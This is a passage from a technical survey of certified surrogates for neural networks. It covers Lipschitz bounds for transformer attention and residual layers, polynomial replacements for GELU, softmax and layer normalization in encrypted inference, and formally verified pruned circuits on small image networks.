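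$$\sqrt3\,\lVert V\rVert \sqrt{\lVert A\rVert^2 R^4 (n+1) + n},$$

where $V$ is the value matrix and $A$ combines the query and key matrices. Layer normalization supplies the radius. With GPT-2 small's radius of 27.7, a text of 1,024 tokens and both norms equal to 1, the bound is about 43,000.

Castin and colleagues constructed inputs to attention layers in BERT, an older language model, on which the measured sensitivity did grow as $\sqrt n$. On passages from *Alice in Wonderland*, it grew only as about $n^{1/4}$, so a text 16 times as long doubled the sensitivity instead of quadrupling it. In pretrained GPT-2, the sensitivity sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because longer texts also produced token vectors with larger norms.

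The growth with $R^2$ comes from rare inputs. For almost any fixed arrangement of tokens, scaling the vectors up far enough makes each token attend to just one other token. Small changes then no longer shift the attention, and the sensitivity is at most about $\lVert V \rVert\sqrt n$, whatever the radius. A worst-case bound must also cover the exceptions, such as the token at zero in the example.

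### Attention and residual layers with known bounds

Some designs avoid the dot product. Kim and colleagues score tokens by the negative squared distance between them, which gives a finite constant on all inputs if the query and key matrices are equal. *LipsFormer*, an earlier vision transformer, uses a scaled cosine similarity. Newhouse and colleagues keep the dot product but limit its inputs, using a variant from Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*:

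$$F(q,k,v) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{d}\right) v .$$

The usual formula divides by $\sqrt d$ instead of $d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a query. Here, the size of a vector is the root mean square (RMS) of its coordinates, and the size of a sequence is the size of its largest token vector.

A small change to the inputs affects the output in two ways. The change in $v$ passes through a weighted average, which cannot enlarge it. Changes in $q$ and $k$ alter the attention weights, and this moves the output by at most $\lVert v\rVert(\lVert k\rVert\lVert\Delta q\rVert + \lVert q\rVert\lVert\Delta k\rVert)$. The Lipschitz constant, relative to the sum of the three changes, is therefore at most

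$$\max\bigl(1,\; \lVert v\rVert \max(\lVert q\rVert, \lVert k\rVert)\bigr).$$

The Lipschitz constant of attention is 1 if its three inputs, $q$, $k$ and $v$, each have size at most 1. Since a change in one token vector can alter all three together, the model also multiplies the layer's output by 1/3.

This safety limits how strongly attention can focus on one token. When queries and keys have size at most 1, every score lies between −1 and 1, so no token can get more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a single token can get at most about 0.7% of the attention.

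The other change lowers the $1+K$ constant of an ordinary residual connection, where $K$ is the constant of the block whose output it adds. With $n$ residual connections in the whole network, the rescaled version computes

$$\Bigl(1-\frac1n\Bigr)x + \frac1n\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

which has a constant of at most $1 + (K-1)/n$. The table gives the resulting bound for 24 connections, the number in the 145-million-parameter models.

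| Constant of each block | Ordinary connections | Rescaled connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 million | 1 |
| 2 | $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ | 2.7 |
| 10 | $10^{25}$ | 2,100 |

For a fixed $K$, the rescaled bound is at most $e^{K-1}$ at any depth. But attention's Lipschitz constant depends on the size of its inputs, so $K$ stays fixed only if the activations stay bounded.

### Accuracy against the certified bound

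In the smaller experiment, Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with three blocks and about 2 million parameters to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. A model with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% validation accuracy and a loss of 1.29. A public baseline with twice as many blocks had a loss of 1.47, although they caution that this baseline may not be well tuned. Their lowest loss was 1.20, from a model with a bound of about 6.

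The larger experiment started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a model of GPT-2's size to a loss of 3.28 on internet text as fast as possible. Newhouse and colleagues used the rescaled layers, removed all normalization and limited the norm of every weight matrix. Without the limits, the modified model diverged during training.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
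|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer, adapted to text | None | $10^{130}$ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 is much weaker than the baseline, with a loss of 5.05 and a perplexity of about 156, against a perplexity of 27 for the baseline. The last model matches the baseline's accuracy but needed four times as much training data. No model in the comparison has a bound between 10 and $10^{105}$, so the results do not show at what accuracy the bound becomes too large to be useful.

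The trade-off can vary, however. In *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning*, Newhouse (2025) had reported bounds of 4, 600 and $10^{274}$ for the same three levels of accuracy.

### Where the $10^{264}$ comes from

With every weight norm set to its limit of 16, a rough calculation from the paper's formulas gives a bound of about $10^{274}$, close enough to show which parts matter. The 12 MLPs contribute a factor of $10^{12}$, and attention contributes the rest. Attention's Lipschitz constant grows with the square of the activations' size, and without normalization the certified limit on that size grows about 47-fold with each pair of attention and MLP layers. This limit reaches about $10^{20}$ by the end of the network, whereas the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160.

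Better limits on the activations would therefore remove most of the excess, but the same formulas would still give about $10^{53}$ even if the inputs to every attention layer had an RMS of at most 1.

The bounds on individual operations can be nearly exact. *Softmax is $1/2$-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax's output never changes by more than half as much as its input, and measures a ratio of 0.4999 on GPT-2's attention scores. Multiplying such bounds through a network makes the overall bound much looser. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes some of this looseness to ignoring properties of the activation function, such as the fact that ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gets tighter bounds for attention by using the attention weights on a particular input, but these bounds hold only near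 that input.

Newhouse and colleagues take the small activations as a sign that their model operates far from the worst case. Small activations are reasonable evidence about the activation limits but weaker evidence about sensitivity, because a function with small outputs can still be steep. For example, $\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 1, but its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. A more direct test measures how strongly the output responds to small changes at many inputs, which gives a lower bound on the true constant. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) combines such lower bounds with upper bounds for ordinary trained networks. The tenfold growth of the edit to TinyLlama's block 15 is also a lower bound of this kind.

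### Whether capable models need large constants

A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself limit a classifier's accuracy. Dividing all the logits by 1,000 divides the constant by 1,000 and leaves every prediction unchanged. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that a function with constant 1 can reproduce essentially any decision boundary between two classes. Such a function may have tiny margins, though, and a language model needs large gaps between logits to give confident probabilities.

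Even with those gaps, the required constant may be moderate. Suppose the vectors for any two different tokens are at least 0.5 apart, and no logit differs by more than 50 between any two texts. Two different texts of equal length differ in at least one token, so their inputs are at least 0.5 apart, and each logit changes by at most 100 times the distance between the inputs. By a classical extension theorem, some function on all real-valued inputs matches the model's logits on every text of that length and has a Lipschitz constant of 100 for each logit. This does not show that a transformer of practical size can compute the function, or that training would find it. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) proves that one class of transformers with built-in Lipschitz limits can approximate any function within a Lipschitz-constrained space, but not that training will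 succeed.

Newhouse and colleagues trained two small image classifiers to the same 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15 and the other with a bound of 7,619. The network with the smaller bound withstood larger adversarial changes to the images.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Their design replaces attention with shifts that move features between neighbouring positions. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning that they preserve the length of every vector, so multiplying their norms gives a much tighter Lipschitz bound than usual. The largest model reached 57.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 49.3% for the best earlier Lipschitz-limited model trained without extra synthetic data. For 41.2% of test images, its prediction was correct and provably unaffected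 by any change to the image of Euclidean length up to 0.14. Accuracy kept rising with width, so scale reduces the accuracy lost to the constraint. The loss is still large, since ResNet18, a far smaller network without the constraint, reaches 69.8%.

For language models, later work has mostly used weight limits to stabilize training. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) applies them to models with up to 8 billion parameters, and *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) finds that they can stabilize training in place of normalization layers. In *Musec* (2026), clipping kept operator norms below 10 at a high learning rate, while norms reached 300 to 400 with plain Muon. Norms below 10 do not give a useful Lipschitz bound for the whole model, because a limit of 8 already gave a bound of $10^{105}$ or more in the 2025 experiments. As of October 2026, Brau,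 Piras and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified robustness comparable to that of convolutional networks (*Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

### What a surrogate would gain

Suppose a surrogate for the model with a bound of 10 replaces all 24 attention and MLP layers, and each replacement has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and an error of at most 0.01. Low-rank truncation meets the condition on the constants because it never increases a matrix's operator norm. The rescaled connections divide each error by 24 and later layers do not amplify it, so the errors add up to at most 0.01 in the final hidden state. The model then multiplies its logits by 8, so the logits are off by at most 0.08. The input domain also follows from the weights, since no activation can have an RMS above about 1.

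Even this bound may be too large to guarantee a prediction. The 0.08 is an RMS over GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so if the whole error fell on one logit, that logit would be off by about 18. By the margin condition, a guaranteed prediction would need a margin of about 25. Using the output weights of the two competing tokens instead of the norm of the whole output matrix should lower the required margin considerably.

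It might seem easier to leave the original model alone and constrain only the surrogate, since the composition theorem can use the surrogate's constants. But if a surrogate block has constant $L$ and stays within $\varepsilon$ of the original block $B$ over the whole domain, then

$$\lVert B(u) - B(v)\rVert \le L\lVert u-v\rVert + 2\varepsilon .$$

The original block must therefore be as smooth as its surrogate, except for variations smaller than $2\varepsilon$. If a trained block changes sharply somewhere in the domain, no surrogate can have both a small Lipschitz constant and a small worst-case error.

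## Polynomials in place of GELU, softmax and layer normalization

Another kind of surrogate keeps a transformer's weight matrices and replaces the nonlinear functions between them with polynomials. These functions are GELU (a smooth function similar to ReLU that many MLPs use), the softmax in attention, and the inverse square root in layer normalization. Each replacement has a calculable worst-case error on a stated interval, but outside that interval the error can be arbitrarily large.

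### Why encrypted computation needs polynomials

Most of these approximations come from cryptography. With homomorphic encryption, a user encrypts a text, a server runs a model on it without being able to read it, and the user decrypts the answer. Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues explain in *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) that modern schemes such as CKKS only support computations that polynomials can represent. The server can add and multiply encrypted numbers, but it cannot directly divide them, take their exponentials or compare them.

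Multiplications also add to the running time, because an encrypted number can go through only a limited number of them before it needs a slow operation called bootstrapping. In *MOAI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the language model BERT-base on encrypted text, and bootstrapping took about 80% of the time. This is a strong reason to keep polynomials short and intervals narrow. But the server cannot see whether an encrypted number has left the interval, so someone has to choose the interval in advance.

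### Minimax and Taylor polynomials

The minimax polynomial of degree $n$ for a function on an interval is the one with the smallest maximum error there. For a continuous function, its error reaches that maximum at $n+2$ or more points, with alternating signs. The Remez algorithm uses this property to find the polynomial. It starts with an initial guess of $n+2$ points and solves for the polynomial whose errors at those points have equal size and alternating signs. It then moves the points to where the error peaks, and repeats until the peaks are equal in size.

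A Taylor polynomial instead matches the function and its derivatives at one point. If that point is zero and the polynomial has degree $q$, the remainder is at most

$$\frac{M\,|x|^{q+1}}{(q+1)!},$$

where $M$ is the largest absolute value of the function's derivative of order $q+1$ between 0 and $x$. A survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS*, describes a system that scales softmax inputs to the interval from −1 to 1 and uses the Taylor polynomial of degree 6 for $e^x$. The formula bounds its error by 0.00054, and the true maximum is 0.00023. The minimax polynomial of the same degree has an error of only 0.0000032, about 70 times smaller, because it spreads the error evenly over the interval.

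### GELU

GELU multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Its output is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones. MPCFormer, one of the systems in the survey, replaces GELU with $0.125x^2+0.25x+0.5$ for all inputs. The table compares this polynomial with $0.05x^2+0.5x+0.625$, which is almost exactly the minimax quadratic on the interval from −10 to 10.

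| Input | GELU | MPCFormer's quadratic | Minimax quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | 45.5 | 10.6 |
| −10 | 0 | 10.5 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 15.5 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 55.5 | 30.6 |

On the interval from −10 to 10, MPCFormer's quadratic approximation to GELU has a worst-case error of 10.5. The minimax quadratic, which has the smallest worst-case error of any quadratic, has an error of 0.625. On wide intervals from $-R$ to $R$, the smallest worst-case error a quadratic can achieve is about $R/16$.

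Higher degrees help, but the degree must grow at least in proportion to $R$ to keep the maximum error fixed, according to a result that Zhang and colleagues cite. The reason is that a polynomial of low degree cannot bend sharply in the middle of a wide interval. Models usually compute GELU as

$$0.5x\Bigl(1+\tanh\bigl[\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(x+0.044715x^3)\bigr]\Bigr),$$

and the tanh term rises by 1.36 between $x=-1$ and $x=1$. A polynomial that stays within 0.01 of this term must rise by at least 1.34, so its slope must reach 0.67 somewhere between those points. Bernstein's inequality limits the slope of such a polynomial near the centre of the interval to about $1.01n/R$. The degree $n$ must therefore be at least about two-thirds of $R$.

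MOAI approximates the tanh term in GELU with a polynomial of degree 23, fitted with the Remez algorithm on the interval from −20 to 10. The GELU formula multiplies this term by $0.5x$, so at $x=-20$ an error of 0.01 in the tanh term becomes an error of 0.1 in GELU.

Other systems use a polynomial only in the middle, where GELU bends, and return 0 to the left and $x$ to the right. BOLT, whose method *EncFormer* (2026) adopts, uses a polynomial of degree 4 between −2.7 and 2.7. The error of the two outer pieces is at most 0.0094 and shrinks further out, so they stay accurate however large the input is.

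However, choosing the right piece requires a comparison. BOLT can make one because several parties exchange messages during the computation. A server working alone has to approximate the comparison with another polynomial, which returns a small number where it should return zero. NEXUS does this with pieces of degree 3 and 6 between −4 and 3, and it supports inputs from −8 to 8. Zhang and colleagues point out that the unused pieces therefore still contribute to the output. At $x=-8$, the degree-6 piece is already far from GELU, so even a small fraction of it matters. BERT-base produced inputs as low as −20, where the leading term of that piece is 244 times as large as at −8.

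Shrinking the input first widens the interval with fewer multiplications. The cubic $x - 4x^3/(27R^2)$ maps every number between $-2R$ and $2R$ to one between $-R$ and $R$, and hardly changes numbers near zero. This suits functions such as tanh, which are nearly flat away from zero. Each further cubic step doubles the width of the interval and triples the degree of the whole polynomial, but the number of multiplications grows only with the logarithm of the width.

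### Softmax

Softmax takes the exponential of every score and divides by the sum. A common polynomial for the exponential comes from the limit that defines it:

$$e^x \approx \Bigl(1+\frac{x}{n}\Bigr)^n .$$

If $n$ is a power of two, this can be computed by repeated squaring. For $n=64$, that takes six squarings, and the error on the interval from −64 to 0 is at most about 0.004, with the maximum near $x=-2$. The formula fails badly further out. At $x=-128$ it gives 1, which is the correct value for $x=0$, and at $x=-200$ it gives about $10^{21}$. Almost all the attention weight would then go to a token that should get almost none.

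The formula underestimates the exponential for large positive inputs. At $x=10$ with $n=64$, it gives about 10,800, roughly half the true value. Many systems therefore subtract the largest score from every score first. This leaves softmax unchanged and makes every input to the exponential zero or negative. The sum of the exponentials then lies between 1 and the number of tokens $N$, so its reciprocal also has a known range.

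Goldschmidt's method computes the reciprocal of a sum $s$ by multiplication alone. Choose a constant $c$ and let $e = 1-cs$. Then

$$\frac1s = c\,(1+e)(1+e^2)(1+e^4)\cdots$$

whenever $e$ lies between −1 and 1. Stopping after $k$ factors leaves a relative error of $|e|^{2^k}$. With $c = 2/(N+1)$ and $N=128$, $e$ is at most 0.984 in size, and ten factors give a relative error of about $10^{-7}$ or less. But if the sum were 140 instead of at most 128, $e$ would be −1.17 and the relative error after ten factors would be about $10^{70}$. A single score 140 below the maximum would be enough to cause this, because the exponential formula with $n=64$ would return about 60,000 for it.

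Zhang and colleagues also use Goldschmidt's method and found that they needed at least ten iterations. The error grew rapidly as the sum approached zero, so they require the sum to stay away from zero. Their published algorithm does not subtract the maximum, so whether the sum meets this requirement depends on the range of the scores.

In *HETAL*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove an error bound for a whole softmax surrogate. HETAL trains the last layer of a classifier on encrypted data, so the range of softmax inputs is hard to fix in advance. During training on MNIST, the largest input grew from 0.38 to over 100.

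Shrinking the inputs with cubic steps doesn't work on its own. If the scores are 8, 10 and 13, clipping each to at most 8 makes them equal, and softmax returns one-third for each instead of the correct 0.006, 0.047 and 0.946. HETAL therefore first subtracts an approximate maximum, which turns the scores into roughly −5, −3 and 0, and then shrinks them.

Suppose a polynomial is within $\epsilon$ of softmax when all $c$ inputs lie between $-R$ and $R$. If each of $m$ shrinking steps widens the interval by a factor $L$, the full surrogate is within $\beta+\epsilon$ of softmax when all inputs lie between $-\tfrac12L^mR$ and $\tfrac12L^mR$, where

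$$\beta = \frac{c-1}{c-1+e^{r}} + \frac{c-1}{c-1+e^{\,r-\kappa r^3}} + \frac{\kappa r^3}{2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{4}{27R^2}\cdot\frac{L^2}{L^2-1}.$$

The first two terms account for scores more than $r$ below the maximum, which should receive little probability. The third accounts for how much the shrinking distorts the other scores. $\beta$ does not depend on $m$, so adding steps enlarges the domain without loosening the bound.

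HETAL uses $R=8$, $L=2$ and five steps, which covers inputs from −128 to 128. For ten classes, the best choice of $r$ is about 5 and gives a bound of about 0.33. Lee and colleagues could not compute the exact maximum, so they tested hundreds of millions of random inputs, and the largest error they found was 0.022. The true worst case lies between 0.022 and 0.33. The bound is not vacuous, but it guarantees little about a probability of 0.5. With the same settings and 1,024 inputs, as in attention over a text of that length, $\beta$ would exceed 1 and the bound would be vacuous.

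*CGF-Softmax* (2026) needs less computation but gives a weaker kind of guarantee. It replaces the sum of exponentials with an estimate of its expected value. If the scores are independent draws from one distribution, the relative error becomes small with high probability as the number of tokens grows. The theorem does not bound the error for adversarially chosen scores.

### Layer normalization

Layer normalization divides a vector by its standard deviation, so the surrogate needs a polynomial for $1/\sqrt v$, where $v$ is the variance of the coordinates. No polynomial can approximate this function all the way to $v=0$, because the function becomes infinite there and a polynomial stays finite. Models add a small constant to the variance, which removes the infinity. With the usual constant of $10^{-5}$, the function is at most about 316, which also bounds the exact layer's sensitivity when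 the gain is 1.

The function is still very steep near zero. One standard way to compute it is Newton's method, which starts from a guess $y$ and repeatedly replaces it with

$$\frac{y\,(3-vy^2)}{2}.$$

If $b$ is the largest variance allowed, $y = 1/\sqrt b$ is a safe starting guess. For much smaller variances this guess is far too low, and each step raises it by a factor of at most 1.5. The number of steps therefore depends on the ratio of the largest allowed variance to the smallest.

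| Range of the variance, including the constant | Steps for a relative error below 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 to 300 | 9 |
| 0.00001 to 300 | 24 |
| 1 to 1 billion | 28 |

If the variance is exactly three times the allowed maximum, the first step gives zero and every later step does too. If the variance is more than five times the maximum, the values grow without limit.

Simple rescaling sometimes avoids the problem. NEXUS computes layer normalization from a sum equal to the variance times the cube of the vector's width. BERT-base has a width of 768, so a variance of 1 gives a sum of about 450 million. Zhang and colleagues say that this is outside the range NEXUS supports, so NEXUS cannot normalize BERT's vectors. They divide by a power of the width before taking the inverse square root.

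### All three in one transformer block

The composition theorem also applies to the operations inside a single block. If a certificate uses the Lipschitz constants of the original functions, the bound on each polynomial's remainder must hold on the inputs that polynomial receives in the surrogate. The interval for each polynomial must therefore contain the original network's range at that point, plus a margin for the accumulated error from earlier operations.

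For a block of GPT-2 small's dimensions, if we leave out the biases in attention and assume that the gain is 1, normalization limits the length of attention's input to 27.7. If the polynomial version can be 1% too large, the limit becomes 28.0. An attention score is calculated by multiplying two such vectors through the matrix that combines queries and keys, then dividing by 8, the square root of the head's width. If that matrix has operator norm 1, each score lies between −98 and 98, so a score can be up to 196 below the largest one. The exponential formula with $n=64$ would fail on this range, but with $n=256$, which takes two more squarings, its worst-case error is about 0.001.

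Even such a small error can add up over many tokens. Suppose one token scores 6 higher than each of 1,023 others. Exact softmax gives the top token 28.3% of the attention, and the surrogate gives it 29.8%. That error passes through the value and output matrices into the residual stream and then the second normalization layer. If the variance there is close to zero, the layer could magnify the error about 300 times.

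The MLP unit in the first section's example had a pre-activation between −41.8 and 41.8 for every possible text, and the 1% margin widens this to about ±42.2. By the argument from Bernstein's inequality, a polynomial needs a degree of at least about 28 to stay within 0.01 of GELU's tanh term on that interval. At the ends of the interval, an error of 0.01 in the tanh term becomes an error of 0.2 in GELU, and the MLP then adds up thousands of such outputs.

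The next block starts by normalizing again, which brings the length back to about 27.7 if the variance is in range. The range of the variance is the hardest to certify. In a transformer that normalizes before every sublayer, each attention or MLP output is bounded, so the weights give an upper limit on the variance of the sum of these outputs. The weights generally give no useful lower limit because the outputs can cancel, so the certificate has to cover everything down to the stabilizing constant.

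### Where the ranges come from

In practice, people mostly measure the ranges. Zhang and colleagues use MOAI without retraining the model, and their interval from −20 to 10 is the one they observed in their experiments. When they compared the encrypted and ordinary versions of BERT-base, they found that the error grew over the first six or seven layers and then levelled off. The two versions gave different answers on 73 of about 10,300 test examples, which supports the approximation on text like the test data. They conclude that the error "remains bounded", but a new text that produced a pre-activation of −30 would be outside the interval.

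*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) makes the same trade-off explicitly. It first computes softmax on scaled-down scores, then repeatedly squares the probabilities and divides by their new sum, which doubles the scores each time. The division needs an inverse square root. The theoretical interval for its input widens with the number of tokens, and covering that interval would require a higher-degree polynomial. The implementation instead measures the input's range in each layer and multiplies it by a safety factor to allow for slightly unusual inputs, but nobody has proved that this factor is large enough for every input.

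Other systems change the model to make its ranges smaller. Zimerman and colleagues found variances between 1 and a billion in transformers they had trained. They added penalties to the training objective for the largest variance in each batch and for large inputs to activation functions. In one model, the largest variance on the test set fell from 3,300 to 300, and the largest input to an activation function from about 70 to 20. The penalties make low-degree polynomials more accurate on typical text, but they don't limit the ranges on other inputs.

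*THE-X* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2022) replaces GELU with ReLU, which the user's device computes. The server sends the encrypted inputs to the device, which decrypts them, applies ReLU and returns the encrypted results. This step works for any input. *THE-X* also replaces softmax with a small network trained on random inputs between −3 and 3. Models normally hide some tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, but this made the softmax approximation fail, so the paper recommends a value between −2 and −5 instead.

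THE-X replaces layer normalization with a learned multiplication and shift of each coordinate. This is a polynomial of degree 1, so it can be computed on encrypted data, but it removes the limit on the vector's length. If the input doubles, the exact layer's output hardly changes, while the surrogate's output doubles apart from the shift. Chen and colleagues saw values of up to 10,000 before normalization and used weight decay to reduce them. On the two-layer BERT-tiny, the full conversion lowered average performance by about 1.5 percentage points, and replacing layer normalization caused most of that drop.

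Ranges proved from weights avoid the risk that an unseen input falls outside them, but they can be much wider. For the Lipschitz-limited transformer with a bound of $10^{264}$, the certified limit on activations was so large that a polynomial approximating GELU would need a degree of about $10^{20}$.

*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) provably bounds the difference between a polynomial network and the original. It starts from a verified bound $\epsilon$ on the polynomial's error in approximating an activation function $\sigma$ over an interval. If the polynomial network's pre-activation is $x$ and the original's is $x-\Delta$, their outputs differ by $\sigma(x)-\sigma(x-\Delta)$, to within $\epsilon$. The method bounds this difference above and below by linear functions, as NeuroDiff does for ReLU networks.

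### Which network the polynomial describes

Cryptographers want a private model that works well, even if it doesn't match the original, so many of them retrain. The survey by Li and colleagues lists systems that replace the exponential in softmax with functions such as $(x+c)^2$, which has quite different values, and then train the new model to imitate the old one's behaviour. MPCFormer is one of these systems, so its quadratic replacement for GELU can work well despite being a poor approximation.

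Zimerman and colleagues replace softmax with an activation function that acts on each attention score separately, and train the new architecture from scratch. After the extra training to shrink the ranges, they substitute the polynomials. The table gives the perplexity on Wikipedia text at each stage (lower is better).

| Stage | 6 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 18.98 | 16.89 |
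| New architecture, trained from scratch | 19.07 | 16.98 |
| After training to shrink the ranges | 19.15 | 17.15 |
| After substituting polynomials | 19.89 | 18.91 |

The polynomial network is a surrogate only for the model in the third row. It shares none of its weights with the ordinary transformer in the first row, so it doesn't explain how that transformer works, even though their perplexities are similar. The last step caused most of the total increase in perplexity, 0.74 of 0.91 for the smaller model and 1.76 of 2.02 for the larger one.

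*NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) uses polynomials for interpretation instead. The method takes a trained MLP and writes its output as one explicit polynomial in the original inputs. The coefficients show how much each variable or combination of variables contributes, as in an ordinary regression. The paper applies the method to simulated data and to real tabular data.

NN2Poly works through the network layer by layer, replacing each activation function with its Taylor polynomial around zero. If a layer receives polynomials of order $Q$ and uses a Taylor polynomial of order $q$, it produces polynomials of order $Qq$. With ten input variables and $q=3$, two hidden layers give order 9 and up to 92,378 coefficients. Three hidden layers give order 27 and up to 348 million. To keep the method practical, Morala and colleagues constrain the network during training.

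The Taylor polynomial is also accurate only near zero. For tanh, the order-3 polynomial $x-x^3/3$ has an error of 0.004 at $x=0.5$ and 0.095 at $x=1$. At $x=2$ it gives −0.67, while tanh is 0.96. A higher order doesn't fix the error at $x=2$, because the Taylor series of tanh diverges for inputs larger than $\pi/2$, about 1.57.

A suitable constraint on the weights would give a worst-case bound. Suppose every input lies between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of each unit's weights and bias add up to at most 1. Every pre-activation then stays between −1 and 1, in both the network and the polynomial. Each hidden layer adds at most 0.095 to the error and doesn't amplify the error from the previous layer, so the error after three hidden layers is at most 0.285. That is still more than a third of 0.76, the largest value these tanh units can produce.

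## Pruned circuits certified on small regions of input

A circuit is a subnetwork that supposedly produces some behaviour of the full network. To test one, researchers keep its units running and fix every other unit to a constant, often zero or the unit's average activation. This step, called patching, turns the circuit into a pruned surrogate for the network. Most methods for finding circuits compare the circuit with the network only on sampled inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits whose error is provably bounded throughout a region around those inputs.

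### Two guarantees for a circuit

Let $f(x)$ be the network's output and $f_C(x \mid \alpha)$ the circuit's output when the removed units have the values $\alpha$. The first guarantee, input robustness, fixes $\alpha$ and requires

$$\lVert f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z},$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ consists of small boxes around a few data points and $\delta$ is a chosen tolerance. This is a limit on the worst-case error over $\mathcal{Z}$.

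The second guarantee, patching robustness, keeps the input at a data point $x$ and varies the replacement values:

$$\lVert f_C(x \mid \alpha(z')) - f(x) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z' \in \mathcal{Z}'.$$

Here $\alpha(z')$ contains the values that the removed units take when the full network runs on $z'$. Using these values addresses the common criticism that a unit may never output zero in normal use, so patching it to zero may create an unrealistic network.

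A standard verifier checks a single network, so Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and the circuit into one larger network. Both parts take the same input, and the output contains both sets of logits. The verifier then tries to prove that no input in the region makes the two sets differ by more than $\delta$. For patching robustness, the parts take separate inputs. The circuit's input stays fixed at $x$ while the full network's input varies, and extra connections copy the full network's activations into the circuit's removed units.

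The search starts from the full network and works backwards from the last layer, trying to remove each component once. It removes a component only if the verifier certifies the smaller circuit. Since verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, each check has a time limit, usually 45 seconds.

### Results on four image networks

The experiments used the verifier α,β-CROWN on small networks. The components are single units for MNIST and filters for the others. A filter is a small pattern detector that a convolutional layer applies across the whole image. The radius is the maximum change allowed in any pixel value.

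| Data set | Task | Components | Radius | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 34 units | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ten kinds of objects and animals | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 |
| GTSRB | 43 German traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| TaxiNet | Guiding an aircraft along a runway | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 |

The MNIST network has layers of 13, 11 and 10 units and an accuracy of 95.2%. The TaxiNet network outputs a single number, and the tolerance of 0.92 is its typical error. For the three classifiers, each circuit had to work in the small regions around three test images of the same class. The search set removed components to zero and produced at least 100 circuits per data set.

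The table compares these circuits with sampled circuits, which the same search found when it tested only the images themselves. "Held" is the share of sampled circuits that stayed within the tolerance over the whole region, excluding the few cases the verifier could not decide.

| Data set | Sampled circuit: size | Held | Certified circuit: size | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
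| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits held by construction, and they needed only 1 to 3 more components on average. The sampled search took at most about 0.3 seconds.

The low rates for sampled circuits are probably due in part to the search, which keeps removing components as long as the error at the images stays below the tolerance. It therefore tends to stop with an error just under the tolerance, and a tiny change to the image can then push the error over. The paper does not report by how much the failed circuits exceeded the tolerance, and an error of 2.01 would matter much less than an error of 10. A fairer comparison would use a search that has a stricter tolerance or also tests perturbed images.

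For the classifiers, the bound covers only the correct class's logit, so it does not guarantee that the circuit predicts the same class as the full network. When Hadad and colleagues required all ten MNIST logits to stay within 4.0, the certified circuits grew from 15.8 to 28.1 of the 34 units. Another criterion, which preserved half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up, needed only 12.0 units but did not constrain the other eight classes.

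The patching experiments used different radii and tolerances. The middle columns show how often circuits found using zero or average replacement values also stayed within tolerance for every replacement value from the region.

| Data set | Radius | Tolerance | Held, zero | Held, average | Certified size | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 of 34 | 12 minutes |
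| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 of 72 | 90 minutes |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2.0 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 of 48 | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 of 8 | 3 minutes |

The CIFAR-10 circuits keep 91% of the filters, so they hardly simplify the network. The verifier also failed to decide 31% of the CIFAR-10 comparisons, and the percentages exclude these undecided cases.

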